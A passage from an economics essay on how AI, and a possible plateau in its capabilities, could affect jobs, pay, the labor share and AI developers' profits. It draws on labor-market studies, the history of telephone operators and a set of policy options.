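Erik Brynjolfsson, whose study did most to raise the alarm about young workers, told the Washington Post in an August interview that he saw "no sign of economy-wide job destruction" (quoted in Slashdot, *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely*, 2026). He expects much more capable AI and faster productivity growth by 2030, with unemployment still in its historical range. But he also called the effects on entry-level jobs "real, persistent and widening", and warned that companies that don't hire beginners now won't have experienced people later.

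That forecast assumes AI keeps improving. A plateau would presumably make mass unemployment less likely still, but it would also reduce the productivity growth he is counting on, and it wouldn't by itself reopen the entry-level jobs.

The Brookings review goes further and calls claims of harm to particular groups premature. Researchers measure exposure to AI in many ways, and the results partly disagree. Clerical jobs, for example, rank high on measures of what AI could do but low on measures of how much people use it. Exposed occupations may also have differed from others in their pandemic hiring, the effects of tariffs or their reliance on immigrants. The effects of earlier technologies took years or decades to show up in economic data.

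These are good reasons not to treat the 19 percent gap as a measurement of AI's effect, but weaker reasons to ignore it, since it has persisted through another year of data and across five other measures of exposure. The review also argues that AI is advancing so fast that findings about current models could soon be obsolete. That problem would mostly go away in a plateau, because economists could study the same technology for years.

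Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, from November 2026, puts more weight on the difference between tasks and jobs. Ten years earlier, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because software would read scans better within five or ten years. US regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, yet radiologists are in shorter supply than ever. Besides reading scans, radiologists compare them with a patient's history, decide what is urgent and sign the reports. An aging population also needs more scans.

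Radiology shows that a job can survive the automation of its best-known task. But it is a favorable example, because radiologists are licensed specialists whose mistakes can kill people. A trainee who spends most of the week checking forms has less work left when software takes over that task.

### What the data can show about a plateau

All of these studies record the effects of older models that people used for a small part of their work. Most of the ADP period predates agents that can finish a day's programming, and the Danish results concern chatbots that are now several generations old. The employment equations show how little such data can reveal about full use. With a reach of 0.3, they give these losses of cognitive employment:

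| Share of reachable work done with AI | Mild | Middle | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fifth (about now) | 1% | 2% | 3.5% |
| Half (around 2030 at the recent pace) | 3% | 6% | 10% |
| All | 6% | 13% | 23% |

The mild and severe cases are only about two and a half points apart now. In the ADP sample, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations has grown about two points less than employment overall. That difference is consistent with any of the three cases and, given the rival explanations, with no effect at all. So the evidence so far neither confirms nor rules out much larger losses once firms use current models for everything they can do. By around 2030 the mild and severe cases would be seven points apart, which national statistics could plausibly detect.

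Some of the present weakness could reverse. Levanon says employers hold back on hiring graduates partly because they expect AI to automate many jobs soon and see no point in training people for those jobs. If AI stopped improving and employers came to believe that it had, they would have less reason to hold back, at least for work that current systems can't do.

In work that current AI systems can do, job losses would build up slowly. Suppose insurers permanently cut their hiring of young claims handlers by a fifth. At first, there would be fewer handlers only among people in their early twenties. Ten years later, there would also be fewer in their mid-thirties, unless insurers recruited from other fields, and total employment would keep falling even though neither the technology nor yearly hiring had changed further.

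## What happens to displaced workers

Most of the claims handlers whom insurers dismiss will find other work, and so will most of the young people they stop hiring. It's less clear what kind of work they will find, how soon, and at what pay. Korinek and colleagues assume that everyone who leaves cognitive work eventually gets a job elsewhere at the going wage. The record of past automation supports that assumption fairly well for the economy as a whole but poorly for the people who lost their jobs.

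### Where new work comes from

No official statistics count new tasks, so Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred them from changes in each industry's labor share, the part of its income that goes to workers. They counted the part of a fall that wages and capital costs could not explain as displacement, and the unexplained part of a rise as reinstatement.

| Period | Displacement lowered US labor demand by | Reinstatement raised it by | New tasks per automated task |
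|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1987 | 0.48% a year | 0.47% a year | About 1 |
| 1987–2017 | 0.70% a year | 0.35% a year | 0.5 |

This method also picks up anything else that changed labor shares, such as weaker unions.

David Autor, Caroline Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, compared successive government lists of job titles. They estimate that about 60 percent of US employment in 2018, and 74 percent of professional employment, was in job titles that didn't exist in 1940. Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, note that US statistical agencies didn't list the job title "web designer" before 1990 or "data scientist" before 2018.

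New titles appeared very unevenly. Using the same data, Esposito and Zhang calculate that titles added in the 1980s accounted for 3.8 percent of work in 1990, while those added in the 1990s accounted for 11.4 percent in 2000. But they cite the economist Jeffrey Lin, who used different lists and found a fall from 8.2 percent in 1990 to 4.4 percent in 2000. Counts of new titles evidently depend a lot on who updated the list and when.

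Esposito and Zhang also compare new work with lost work from 1990 to 2018. They divide the work in new job titles by the losses in occupations that lagged overall employment growth, and get 1.09, about twice Acemoglu and Restrepo's ratio of 0.5 for nearly the same years. The higher ratio reflects more than automation, because a new title counts even if it had nothing to do with automation, and an occupation can shrink because of imports or changing tastes. I put more weight on the lower ratio because Acemoglu and Restrepo at least try to isolate changes in what machines do. If the higher ratio is closer to the truth, though, the 5 to 13 percent fall in cognitive employment estimated earlier is too pessimistic.

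Neither ratio shows who gets the new work. As Autor and Thompson point out, factory workers who lost their jobs to machines rarely became computer programmers.

### Would new tasks last longer if AI stopped improving?

A new task helps workers only until a machine takes it over. In chess and Go, teams of a person and a computer briefly beat the best people and the best programs, but the programs soon improved so much that the human partner added nothing. Autor and Thompson expect such partnerships to last where AI progress is slow, and a plateau would be the extreme case of slow progress. If our claims handler starts hearing appeals from customers the system turned down, and the AI of 2026 can't do that well, the work stays with people.

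This protection has gaps. A general-purpose model could do some new tasks from the day they appear. In a method freeze, developers could also train a model on appeals once they had enough recorded examples.

A plateau might also reduce the number of new tasks. Autor and Thompson argue that the most important new work comes from doing things that were previously impossible, as when radio and aircraft created new professions. AI that stopped gaining abilities would make fewer such things possible, though people could still find new uses for the abilities it has.

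An example with invented numbers shows how these effects trade off. Suppose that with improving AI, firms create new human tasks equal to 1 percent of all work each year, and AI takes over each task after eight years. New tasks then build up to 8 percent of work and stay there. Now suppose that in a plateau firms create new tasks half as fast, but AI never takes them over. New tasks would make up 4 percent of work after eight years, reach 8 percent after sixteen, and keep growing. Workers would be worse off in the plateau than with improving AI for the first sixteen years and better off after that, but someone who is 55 when the plateau begins would probably retire before seeing the benefit.

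### Old firms shrink before new firms grow

Jobs can disappear years before new ones replace them. Esposito and Zhang trace this lag in the early computer era. From 1982 to 1998, newly founded US firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms lost a net total of about 0.96 million a year. That comparison is biased in favor of new firms, because a firm can only add jobs when it is founded. A better test compares 84 industries by how much their occupations were exposed to automation patents in the 1980s.

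By 1982, in industries one standard deviation more exposed than average, firms founded before 1977 had lost an extra 5 percent of the industry's 1978 employment, while newer firms had gained less than 1 percent. By 1998 the estimates were a loss of 9.4 percent and a gain of 5.9 percent, but the margins of error were larger than the estimates. The early losses are well established, but the evidence for a later recovery at new firms is only suggestive.

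In Esposito and Zhang's model, AI reduces paid work much more when it improves suddenly than when it improves gradually. AI makes existing products cheaper to produce and new businesses easier to start, but firms need time to find customers for the additional output. If AI becomes 50 percent more efficient overnight, paid hours immediately fall by 4.6 percent and real wages by 9 percent, and hours take about three years to recover. If the same gain arrives over seven years, hours dip by only 0.23 percent and recover in just under seven years, because growth in sales and new products absorbs most of each year's savings.

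Adoption during a plateau would probably take longer than seven years, so the model implies an even smaller dip. However, it treats the country as one household that shares all income and supplies all labor, so it can't represent one person losing a career. The small dip in total hours could be the net result of large losses for some people and gains for others. The recovery in the model also depends partly on new businesses. Two 2026 studies that Esposito and Zhang cite found 10 to 20 percent more business formation in industries where AI helps founders most, but payroll data through early 2026 don't yet show extra hiring at new workplaces in the industries most exposed to AI.

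### The telephone operators

The automation of telephone exchanges is the best-documented case of a machine eliminating most of a large occupation, and it affected current and future workers very differently. In 1920, operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. About 4 percent of young, white, American-born working women did this job, and AT&T, which dominated the US telephone industry, was the country's largest employer.

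Machines that could connect calls existed from 1889, but AT&T introduced its first dial service only in November 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia. It replaced its last local operators, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in June 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) attributes the delay first to how closely switching was tied to the rest of AT&T's business, from equipment to prices and billing. AT&T had to adapt both the machines and the business before they worked together. The machines also paid off mainly in big cities. Each new subscriber could call everyone already on the network, so the number of possible connections grew much faster than the number of subscribers, and operators struggled to keep up. Smaller places adopted the machines as equipment improved and towns grew.

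In any one city, though, the change was abrupt. After two or three years of preparation, technicians cut the wires to the old switchboards and connected the new machines within minutes. The number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent.

Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied what happened to these women and to those who came after them. Many women changed their names when they married, which makes them hard to follow between censuses, so Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that amateur genealogists had compiled online. They compared operators in cities that switched to dial with operators in cities that hadn't, and with similar women from the same neighborhoods who had other jobs. To study later cohorts, they compared young women in about 2,800 cities before and after the change.

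| Effect of the switch to dial | Operators at the time, up to ten years later | Later cohorts, ages 16–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of having a job | Down about 4 points, or 7 points for those over 25 | No measurable change |
| Typical pay in the occupations of those who worked | Down about 5% | Down about 1% |
| Where they worked | Fewer as operators, and few in other telephone jobs | More as secretaries, typists and waitresses |

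Older operators suffered most. Among those over 25, more than half of the decline in operators came from women who stopped working. Older operators were also more likely to move away. The figures probably understate the harm, since many operators would have left the workforce within ten years anyway, and the pay comparison uses the typical wage in each occupation, not what each woman earned.

Later cohorts did well because other employers found work for the women AT&T no longer hired. Most of the growth in secretarial work came from local industries that hadn't employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that some lawyers and doctors had wanted a stenographer but couldn't compete with the telephone company for staff. A richer economy from dial telephones doesn't explain why these cohorts did well, since telephone companies often raised their rates after the change and dialing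 saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone each year.

That recovery was incomplete in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, where the switch to dial telephones reduced young women's employment. The wage data are too imprecise to rule out a 10 percent rise or fall.

The case is only a partial guide to an AI plateau. Displaced operators could move into office work because switching equipment could never take over typing. Similarly, AI that stopped improving would not take over jobs it could not already do. But AI already covers much of the office work that absorbed would-be operators, and it affects far more jobs than the roughly 2 percent of young women's jobs that disappeared in each city. Displaced office workers would need to move into other jobs, probably ones that involve physical work or personal contact.

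The people affected may also be different. AT&T needed a full staff at its switchboards until the night of the change and far fewer operators the next morning, mainly for long-distance, information and emergency calls. An insurer can automate one type of claim at a time and leave vacancies unfilled, so the first people affected are those it would otherwise have hired. Those people are young and adaptable, like the later cohorts of women who became typists. If an insurer instead replaced its claims system all at once, its older claims handlers would be in much the same position as the operators.

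### How long the losses last

People who lose long-held jobs often never regain their former earnings. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) followed Pennsylvania workers who had spent at least six years with their employer. Those who left firms during mass layoffs were still earning about 25 percent less than expected roughly five years later. Their earnings had started to fall before they lost their jobs. With the same percentage loss, a claims handler who would otherwise have earned $60,000 a year would earn $45,000.

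Workers lose more from a layoff when the economy is weak. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), Steven Davis and Till von Wachter estimated the lifetime losses from mass layoffs for men with at least three years at a large employer. These men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings when national unemployment was below 6 percent, and 2.8 years when it was above 8 percent. Total unemployment stays below 5 percent in Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario and rises to about 12 percent in their extreme one. Sudden adoption would therefore cause more layoffs and make each one more costly.

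Job loss can harm health too. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) found that death rates among long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania rose by 50 to 100 percent in the year after displacement and were still 10 to 15 percent higher two decades later.

Young people who start in a bad job market usually recover better. Philip Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Andrew Heisz (2012) studied Canadian college graduates and found that graduating in a typical recession reduced initial earnings by about 9 percent. The gap halved within five years and disappeared within ten, partly because graduates moved to better employers. Recessions end, but the trainee jobs lost during an AI plateau may never come back. A graduate who can't become a claims handler would then have to catch up in some other occupation.

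### When losses concentrate in one place

National averages can also hide damage to particular regions, as they did when imports from China surged. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) compared local labor markets that made the kinds of goods China began exporting with others that didn't. It attributed about a quarter of the decline in US manufacturing employment from 1990 to 2007 to this competition. Exposed areas had lower wages and more people out of work, and more residents claimed disability and other benefits. Few people moved away, though economists had expected more to.

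The damage lasted well after imports leveled off around 2010. In *Places versus People* (2025), Autor, Dorn, Hanson and colleagues found that total employment in exposed places had more than recovered by 2019. But most of the recovery came from people who hadn't been in the local workforce when the factories closed, including young adults and immigrants. They took jobs in health care, education, retail and hospitality, often at low pay. Few former factory workers moved into these jobs, and workers who had been there from the start didn't fully recover their earnings. Cities had similarly replaced the operators' jobs without restoring the operators' careers.

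Competition from China eliminated 2 to 2.4 million US jobs from 1999 to 2011, by one widely cited estimate. Even if AI stalls near current levels, it could push more people than that out of cognitive work. But office jobs are more evenly spread across the country than furniture or textile factories were, and large cities offer more alternatives. The exceptions would be places that depend on one kind of office work, such as a town whose main employer is a call center or an insurer's processing department.

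### Why some workers' pay rises

Automation can also raise or lower the pay of people who keep their jobs. In 1980, accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did a lot of routine work that computers later took over. By 2018, accounting clerks' wages had risen 39 percent while their employment had fallen 32 percent. Inventory clerks' wages had fallen 13 percent while their employment had grown 175 percent.

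Autor and Thompson argue that automating the easy parts of a job raises its pay because fewer people can do the work that remains, while automating the expert parts lowers pay because more people can compete for the job. Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic, which left clerks with harder problems. Scanners and inventory systems took over tracking and pricing, which left counting and stocking that almost anyone could do.

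To test this idea, they followed 303 occupations from 1980 to 2018 and measured the expertise each task required by how specialized the words describing it were. When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by about 18 percent. Losing tasks had a separate effect, reducing both wages and employment.

A typical accounting clerk did not necessarily get a 39 percent raise. If the least skilled clerks left, average pay would have gone up even if everyone who stayed earned the same as before. Some of the gain may therefore have come from people losing jobs they no longer qualified for.

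The same AI system can affect workers in one office differently. If it checks forms and drafts letters, a senior claims handler can spend more time on disputed injuries and may earn more. A trainee's expertise is mostly knowing the policy rules well enough to check a form, which the system would now do. Autor and Thompson make the same argument about programmers. They predict that AI will lower entry-level pay but could increase employment, because people without deep technical skills could do the work.

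The ADP payroll data don't yet fit that prediction. They show that employment of young people in exposed occupations has fallen while their pay has stayed about the same. Pay may be slow to adjust, or AI may be doing so much of juniors' former work that employers need fewer of them at any wage. A plateau would at least let workers find out which parts of their jobs are still theirs to do, without the answer changing every few months.

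### Help for people who lose jobs

Some of the most encouraging evidence is for wage insurance, which pays part of the difference when someone who lost a job takes a new one at lower pay. A US program for workers displaced by trade paid half the difference for up to two years. Autor and Thompson report that Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found eligible workers returned to work about three months sooner and earned about $18,000 more over four years, not counting the insurance payments. The program also paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower unemployment benefits. It didn't push people into worse jobs or help them move back to better ones faster.

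The wage insurance program limited payments to $10,000 per person. Someone whose pay fell from $50,000 to $37,500 would lose $125,000 over ten years, and the insurance would replace at most 8 percent of that. Wage insurance is more useful for shortening unemployment than for compensating people for a lost career.

Retraining has a more uneven record. David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber (2018) reviewed more than 200 evaluations of employment programs and found that average effects were near zero in the short run but larger after two or three years, especially for programs that taught skills. Hyman studied trade-displaced workers whose applications for retraining and extended benefits happened to reach more lenient officials. Approved workers earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years, but their yearly advantage had vanished by the end. Retraining seems to be more reliable at helping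 people through a transition than at permanently improving their careers.

Training programs designed with employers in a particular industry have done better. Lawrence Katz and colleagues (2022) reviewed randomized trials of programs that screened applicants, taught skills for specific jobs, and helped people find work. The programs raised earnings by 12 to 34 percent. Most participants were low-wage workers who had passed the screening, so the trials are not good evidence that a 55-year-old claims handler would gain as much.

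Longer unemployment benefits mainly protect people's living standards while they look for work. Peter Ganong and Pascal Noel (2019) found that household spending fell by about 12 percent when benefits ran out. Longer benefits also lengthen some job searches, which is the usual objection to them, but Gabriel Chodorow-Reich and colleagues (2019) estimated that extending US benefits from 26 to 99 weeks during the Great Recession raised the unemployment rate by at most 0.3 percentage points.

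Automatic extensions of unemployment benefits would help most in a sudden wave of layoffs, since workers wouldn't have to wait for Congress to act. Under one existing trigger, which is optional for states, extra weeks begin when a state's unemployment rate reaches 6.5 percent and is at least 10 percent higher than in the same period of either of the previous two years. A rapid rise to 12 percent unemployment would meet both conditions. A slow decline in office work might never meet either, even if it left many people without the careers they had trained for. A trigger based on long-term unemployment within an occupation would fit a plateau better, though officials would need reliable data for each occupation.

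### Help for people who never get hired

Most of this help requires a previous job. A graduate who has never worked can't claim wage insurance and usually can't claim unemployment benefits. Rules that make dismissals harder don't help the graduate either, and could make employers more reluctant to hire.

A government that tracked only layoffs could miss most of the jobs lost to AI. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated market of 300 workers in which AI systems compete for jobs. When AI costs 70 percent as much as a person, 12 fewer people end up employed. Making dismissals too expensive reduces that loss only to 5, because firms still fill vacancies with AI. When AI costs as much as a person, firms dismiss nobody, yet 28 fewer people have jobs. The paper does not estimate effects in real markets, and its AI systems have the unrealistic advantage of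 applying for jobs endlessly.

Entrants need ways to gain experience that employers no longer pay for. Autor and Thompson point to apprenticeships, medical residencies and legal clerkships, in which beginners practice under supervision before anyone relies on them. They also suggest wider use of simulators, like those used to train pilots. An insurance trainee could settle hundreds of simulated claims, including rare and difficult ones, with AI playing an angry customer. Such training is most useful for skills that AI can teach but can't use well itself.

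Governments could also address the shortage directly by subsidizing trainee positions. Some of the money would go to employers for people they would have hired anyway, so a subsidy should probably depend on a firm increasing its number of trainees. Even without AI, firms have a reason to underinvest in training, because competitors can hire their trainees as soon as the training is finished.

Retraining would be a better investment if AI stopped improving. A two-year course is risky when AI might be able to do the job by graduation. After a plateau, colleges and employers could train people for work that AI does badly and be reasonably confident that the work would still exist. They would still need to check whether AI could already do the work but employers had been slow to adopt it. For example, if colleges trained many more insurance clerks because few insurers had installed the software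 yet, students would pay tuition and then face displacement when insurers installed it.

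## Who receives the income

Retraining, wage insurance and trainee subsidies need funding. Automation saves money, but mostly for people other than those who lost their jobs. When an insurer stops paying a claims handler to read windshield claims, part of the old wage goes to the owners of computing equipment and part may go to an AI developer. The insurer keeps the rest, unless competition forces it to cut premiums.

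### How wages become capital income

Suppose a handler's work on a file costs $20 and an AI system does it for $19. The insurer saves only $1, but the handler loses $20 of paid work, and $19 now goes to software, chips and electricity. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, the whole wage bill of an automated piece of work moves to capital in this way, however small the saving. (In reality some of the $19 pays engineers and electricians, but the model counts it all as capital income.)

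Two other forces affect the labor share. Work that people still do becomes expensive relative to automated work, and since employers need both, they spend a larger part of their budgets on human work, which raises the labor share. But if machines are scarce, their rental price rises, and employers spend more on them for the same reason, which lowers it. In the substantial scenario, automation alone would lower the labor share by nearly 7 percent. The first force raises it by about 2 percent and the second lowers it by 1.5 percent, so the share falls from 60 percent of income to about 56 percent.

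| Start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labor income, compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total pay in cognitive occupations | −0.3% | −4.6% | −31.0% |
| Total capital income | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |

In the substantial scenario, the labor share falls four points, almost as much as the US labor share fell over the four decades after 1980. In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn about what they would have earned without AI, and owners of capital receive the entire increase in output.

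These results depend on how easily the economy can add capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1 percent rise in the rental price of capital increases its supply by 3 percent. If supply increased by only 1 percent, the labor share in the extreme scenario would fall to 41.2 percent and the average wage would be 9 percent lower than without AI. With unlimited capital at an unchanged price, the labor share would be 49.1 percent and the average wage would be 30 percent higher than without AI. Workers can be much better off even if their share of a larger economy shrinks.

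The same equations can describe a plateau. The table below assumes, as before, a reach of 0.3, a gain per task of 0.30, and AI doing all the work within its reach.

| Plateau, reach 0.3 | Mild | Middle | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor share, capital supply as in the scenarios | 55% | 49% | 41% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +5% | −1% | −9% |
| Labor share, unlimited capital | 57% | 52% | 46% |
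| Average wage, compared with no AI | +9% | +10% | +12% |

Adoption would take a decade or more, which would give firms time to build, so the economy would probably end up closer to the lower two rows. Even then, the middle case would cut the labor share twice as much as the substantial scenario does. The results depend on the assumed automation share and number of new tasks, which nobody has measured well. But they show that a modest technology could move a lot of income if firms used it everywhere.

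That income would go to a fairly small group of owners. According to the Federal Reserve, the richest tenth of US households own close to nine-tenths of the stocks and mutual fund shares that households hold. Pension funds spread ownership somewhat further.

### Compensating workers, and taxing capital to do it

In the extreme scenario, the economy gains almost three times as much as cognitive workers lose. Keeping cognitive workers' total income where it would have been without AI would take about 9 percent of GDP a year, about what Social Security and Medicare cost together. Everyone else would still be more than 20 percent better off. Korinek and colleagues point out that governments have never made transfers on that scale in response to technological change.

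Workers' losses can be harder to compensate when the technology is less powerful. In the unfavorable case, AI has the same reach, use and gain per task as in the substantial scenario, but firms automate 90 percent of the tasks they use it for, no new tasks appear, displaced workers struggle to switch occupations, and capital is slow to expand. GDP is 7.2 percent higher than without AI, but total labor income is lower by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP. Protecting the income of cognitive occupations would take 84 percent of the GDP gain, or about 6 percent of GDP a year, leaving very little for anyone else. A plateau partly resembles this case because the gain per task stays small while displacement keeps growing.

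(Anthropic's own institute published these estimates, so a company that hopes to receive some of this income paid for the research. A finding that capital gains far more than workers is not an obviously convenient one for it.)

The most direct way to raise the money is to tax capital income. The usual objection is that investors would build less, and workers with fewer machines to work with would earn less. The size of this effect depends on the same supply response as before. If the amount of capital hardly reacts to its return, a tax does little harm, but if it reacts strongly, workers bear much of the tax. The 84 percent case assumes a weak reaction, so taxing capital would do the least harm in the case where workers need the most help. The reaction might strengthen during a long plateau, because investors who expect the tax to continue can put later money elsewhere.

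Before adding new taxes, governments could stop subsidizing automation that saves nothing. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that US taxes took more than 25 percent of the return to labor but only 5 to 10 percent of the return to equipment and software. Suppose an insurer can have a file processed by a handler who earns $20 for it or by a machine that costs $21. If taxes raise the cost of the handler to $25 and leave the machine at $21, the insurer will automate even though the machine uses more resources. Taxing the two more equally would stop this automation without affecting the kind that saves a lot. If AI capabilities stall, it would also be more useful than a special tax on AI, since officials would struggle to define which software counts as AI.

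### What AI developers earn now

AI developers' sales have grown extraordinarily fast, but their profits have not.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Same quarter in 2025 | $1.4 billion | A little over a third of that |
| Operating loss in the 2026 quarter | $0.6 billion | About $10.9 billion |
| Latest yearly pace of sales | $81 billion (end of October) | $50 billion (end of November) |

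*Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) summarizes the securities filing that contains Anthropic's quarterly figures. *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives its latest annualized revenue. OpenAI's figures are less certain. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites one person as the source for the quarter's revenue, and the operating loss comes from *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (GameBusiness.jp, 2026). OpenAI's annualized revenue hadn't changed in two months, according to *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026), and its quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below its projections.

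Anthropic took about 63 percent of the two companies' combined revenue in the third quarter, up from under 30 percent a year earlier. That figure excludes Google, which earns much of its AI income through other products, so it isn't a share of the whole market. Still, a leader that loses first place within a year has little hold on its customers. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, calculate that the two companies' combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion in August.

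AI developers' latest revenue figures add up to about $131 billion a year worldwide. In the substantial scenario, four percentage points of US income move from labor to capital. US GDP is over $30 trillion, so that shift would be worth about $1.2 trillion a year. Developers' revenue would have to grow roughly ninefold to capture all of it, and they would still have to pay their suppliers. Most of the income would presumably go to owners of other capital or to the firms that use AI.

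A good deal of developers' revenue already goes to suppliers. Anthropic spent $17.5 billion in the third quarter, against revenue of $17.0 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts its spending on short-term computing capacity alone at about $5 billion. Chipmakers and cloud companies operate in more concentrated markets than developers do. Nvidia kept about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs in its 2025 fiscal year. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held a little over 60 percent of the global cloud infrastructure market in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group.

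### Profits when nobody can pull ahead

A developer can charge a high price when its model is better than the alternatives. For the insurer in the earlier example, a handler costs $40 per claim and checks cost $10. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 99 percent of the time completes 82 percent of claims, which saves the insurer about $22.70 per claim before the price of the model. A model that gets each step right 97 percent of the time completes 54 percent and saves $11.75. If the weaker model's developer charges only its running cost of $2 per claim, the stronger model's developer can charge up to about $13 before the insurer prefers the weaker one.

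Now suppose the weaker model catches up because the frontier has stopped. Competition pushes both prices toward $2, and the insurer's saving rises from about $10 per claim to almost $21. The developer loses $11 per claim, all of which goes to the insurer. (The numbers are invented.)

Recent results fit this picture. Nolan reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters. The Straits Times credits OpenAI's recovery partly to "aggressive price cuts". Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144 to 47 percent, which *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) attributes to its models losing ground to rivals in practical quality. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic expects to lose to competitors unless AI speeds up its own research, which a plateau rules out for everyone. Companies tend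 to list every conceivable danger in such filings, but this one concerns the core of Anthropic's business plan.

Profits might rise at first, though. Suppose a developer takes in $100 and spends $40 on serving customers, $45 on training and research, and $15 on everything else, so it breaks even. If it stops training and research, it makes a $45 profit, which shrinks as rivals cut prices and is gone once prices have fallen by 45 percent. How long that takes depends on the kind of stall. Under a capability ceiling, open-weight models would soon catch up, and anyone with chips could sell access to them. In a model freeze, open-weight models would stay behind, and a few leading companies might easily avoid undercutting one another.

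Long-term computing contracts could protect the leading AI companies or ruin them. Anthropic has told investors that capacity under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than under its multi-year deals, so a newcomer that has to rent by the month starts at a disadvantage. But long contracts also resemble debt. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. That averages about $108 billion a year, a third more than its current yearly sales. If a plateau stopped its sales from growing, Anthropic would have to pay for capacity it couldn't use profitably. Owners of chips and data centers would still get paid, unless their customers went bankrupt.

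Customer data matter most in a method freeze, where developers can still train models on new kinds of work. A company that already handles claims for 50 insurers would see more unusual cases than a newcomer, and could train models on them if its contracts allowed. Under a capability ceiling, such data would mostly help developers build cheaper models.

Distribution is probably a more durable advantage. Microsoft and Google can put AI into office software that millions of people already have open, and most firms won't shop around to save a few cents per document.

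Switching costs look smaller for now. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for what they use, and a smaller part comes from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Customers who pay by use can usually switch suppliers for their next task, though they first have to test the new model on their own work. If moving to another model costs our insurer $5 million and it handles a million claims a year, then over five years its supplier can charge about $1 per claim more than a rival without losing the customer, much less than the $11 a better model was worth. An insurer with 50,000 claims a year would be far easier to exploit, because even if moving cost it only $1 million, the extra charge could reach $4 per claim.

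Interoperability rules would address this problem directly. They could give customers the right to take their instructions, records and test results to another supplier in a usable form. Standard ways of connecting models to office software would also help. These rules are relatively cheap, and they would become more useful as models became more alike. They would not reduce concentration in chips and cloud services, where competition authorities would have to look at mergers, exclusive supply deals and shareholdings between suppliers and developers. Antitrust cases take years, but in a plateau the market would be less likely to change completely before the judgment.

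Where high profits persist despite competition, a cash-flow tax could collect some of them without discouraging investment, because it lets a company deduct the full cost of an investment at once. Under a 30 percent tax, a company that builds a $100 million data center pays $30 million less tax that year, so it has $70 million of its own money in the project. If the center brings in $120 million the next year, the company pays $36 million in tax and keeps $84 million. The government has in effect bought 30 percent of the project, and the company earns 20 percent on its $70 million, the same return as without the tax.

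The arithmetic works only if companies with losses get refunds, so the government might have to pay AI developers at first. A 30 percent refund on OpenAI's operating loss would have been over $3 billion in a single quarter. A country also can't tax profits that arise elsewhere. If a call center in Manila loses its contracts to an American model, workers in the Philippines lose wages, but most of the new profit is in the United States.

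### Will large firms take the savings?

If every insurer can buy the same model for $2 a claim, competition should eventually pass most of the savings on to policyholders. Large insurers can keep more if using AI well has a fixed cost. For example, if connecting and testing the system costs $2 million a year and AI saves $20 per claim, an insurer with a million claims a year would gain $18 million, while one with 50,000 would lose $1 million.

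Economists call the most productive and profitable firms in an industry superstar firms. These firms typically pay workers a smaller share of their revenue, so the labor share can fall as they grow even if no firm changes the share it pays. Suppose a large insurer pays workers 40 percent of its value added and its small competitors pay 70 percent. If the large insurer has half the market, workers get 55 percent overall. If it grows to 70 percent of the market, workers get 49 percent. In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), David Autor, David Dorn and colleagues found that the labor share had fallen most in US industries where sales became most concentrated, and that the shift of sales between firms explained most of the fall.

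The Census Bureau's surveys found that large firms adopt AI more often, but that doesn't mean AI helps them win customers. Tania Babina, Anastassia Fedyk and colleagues (2024) found that US firms that invested more in AI during the 2010s grew faster, that this growth was mostly among firms that were already large, and that their industries became more concentrated. But firms then had to hire specialists and build models from their own data, while a small firm today can rent a better model than any of them had.

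In *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, a brief for the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), Fruits and Stout (2026) argue that the supply of models may stay concentrated while AI makes the markets that use them more competitive. They cite a study by Junhui Jeff Cai and colleagues of business registrations before and after ChatGPT's release. After the release, more first-time founders and founders with little money started companies, and their founding teams were smaller. AI apparently did some of the work that once required a founder to have a partner or an employee.

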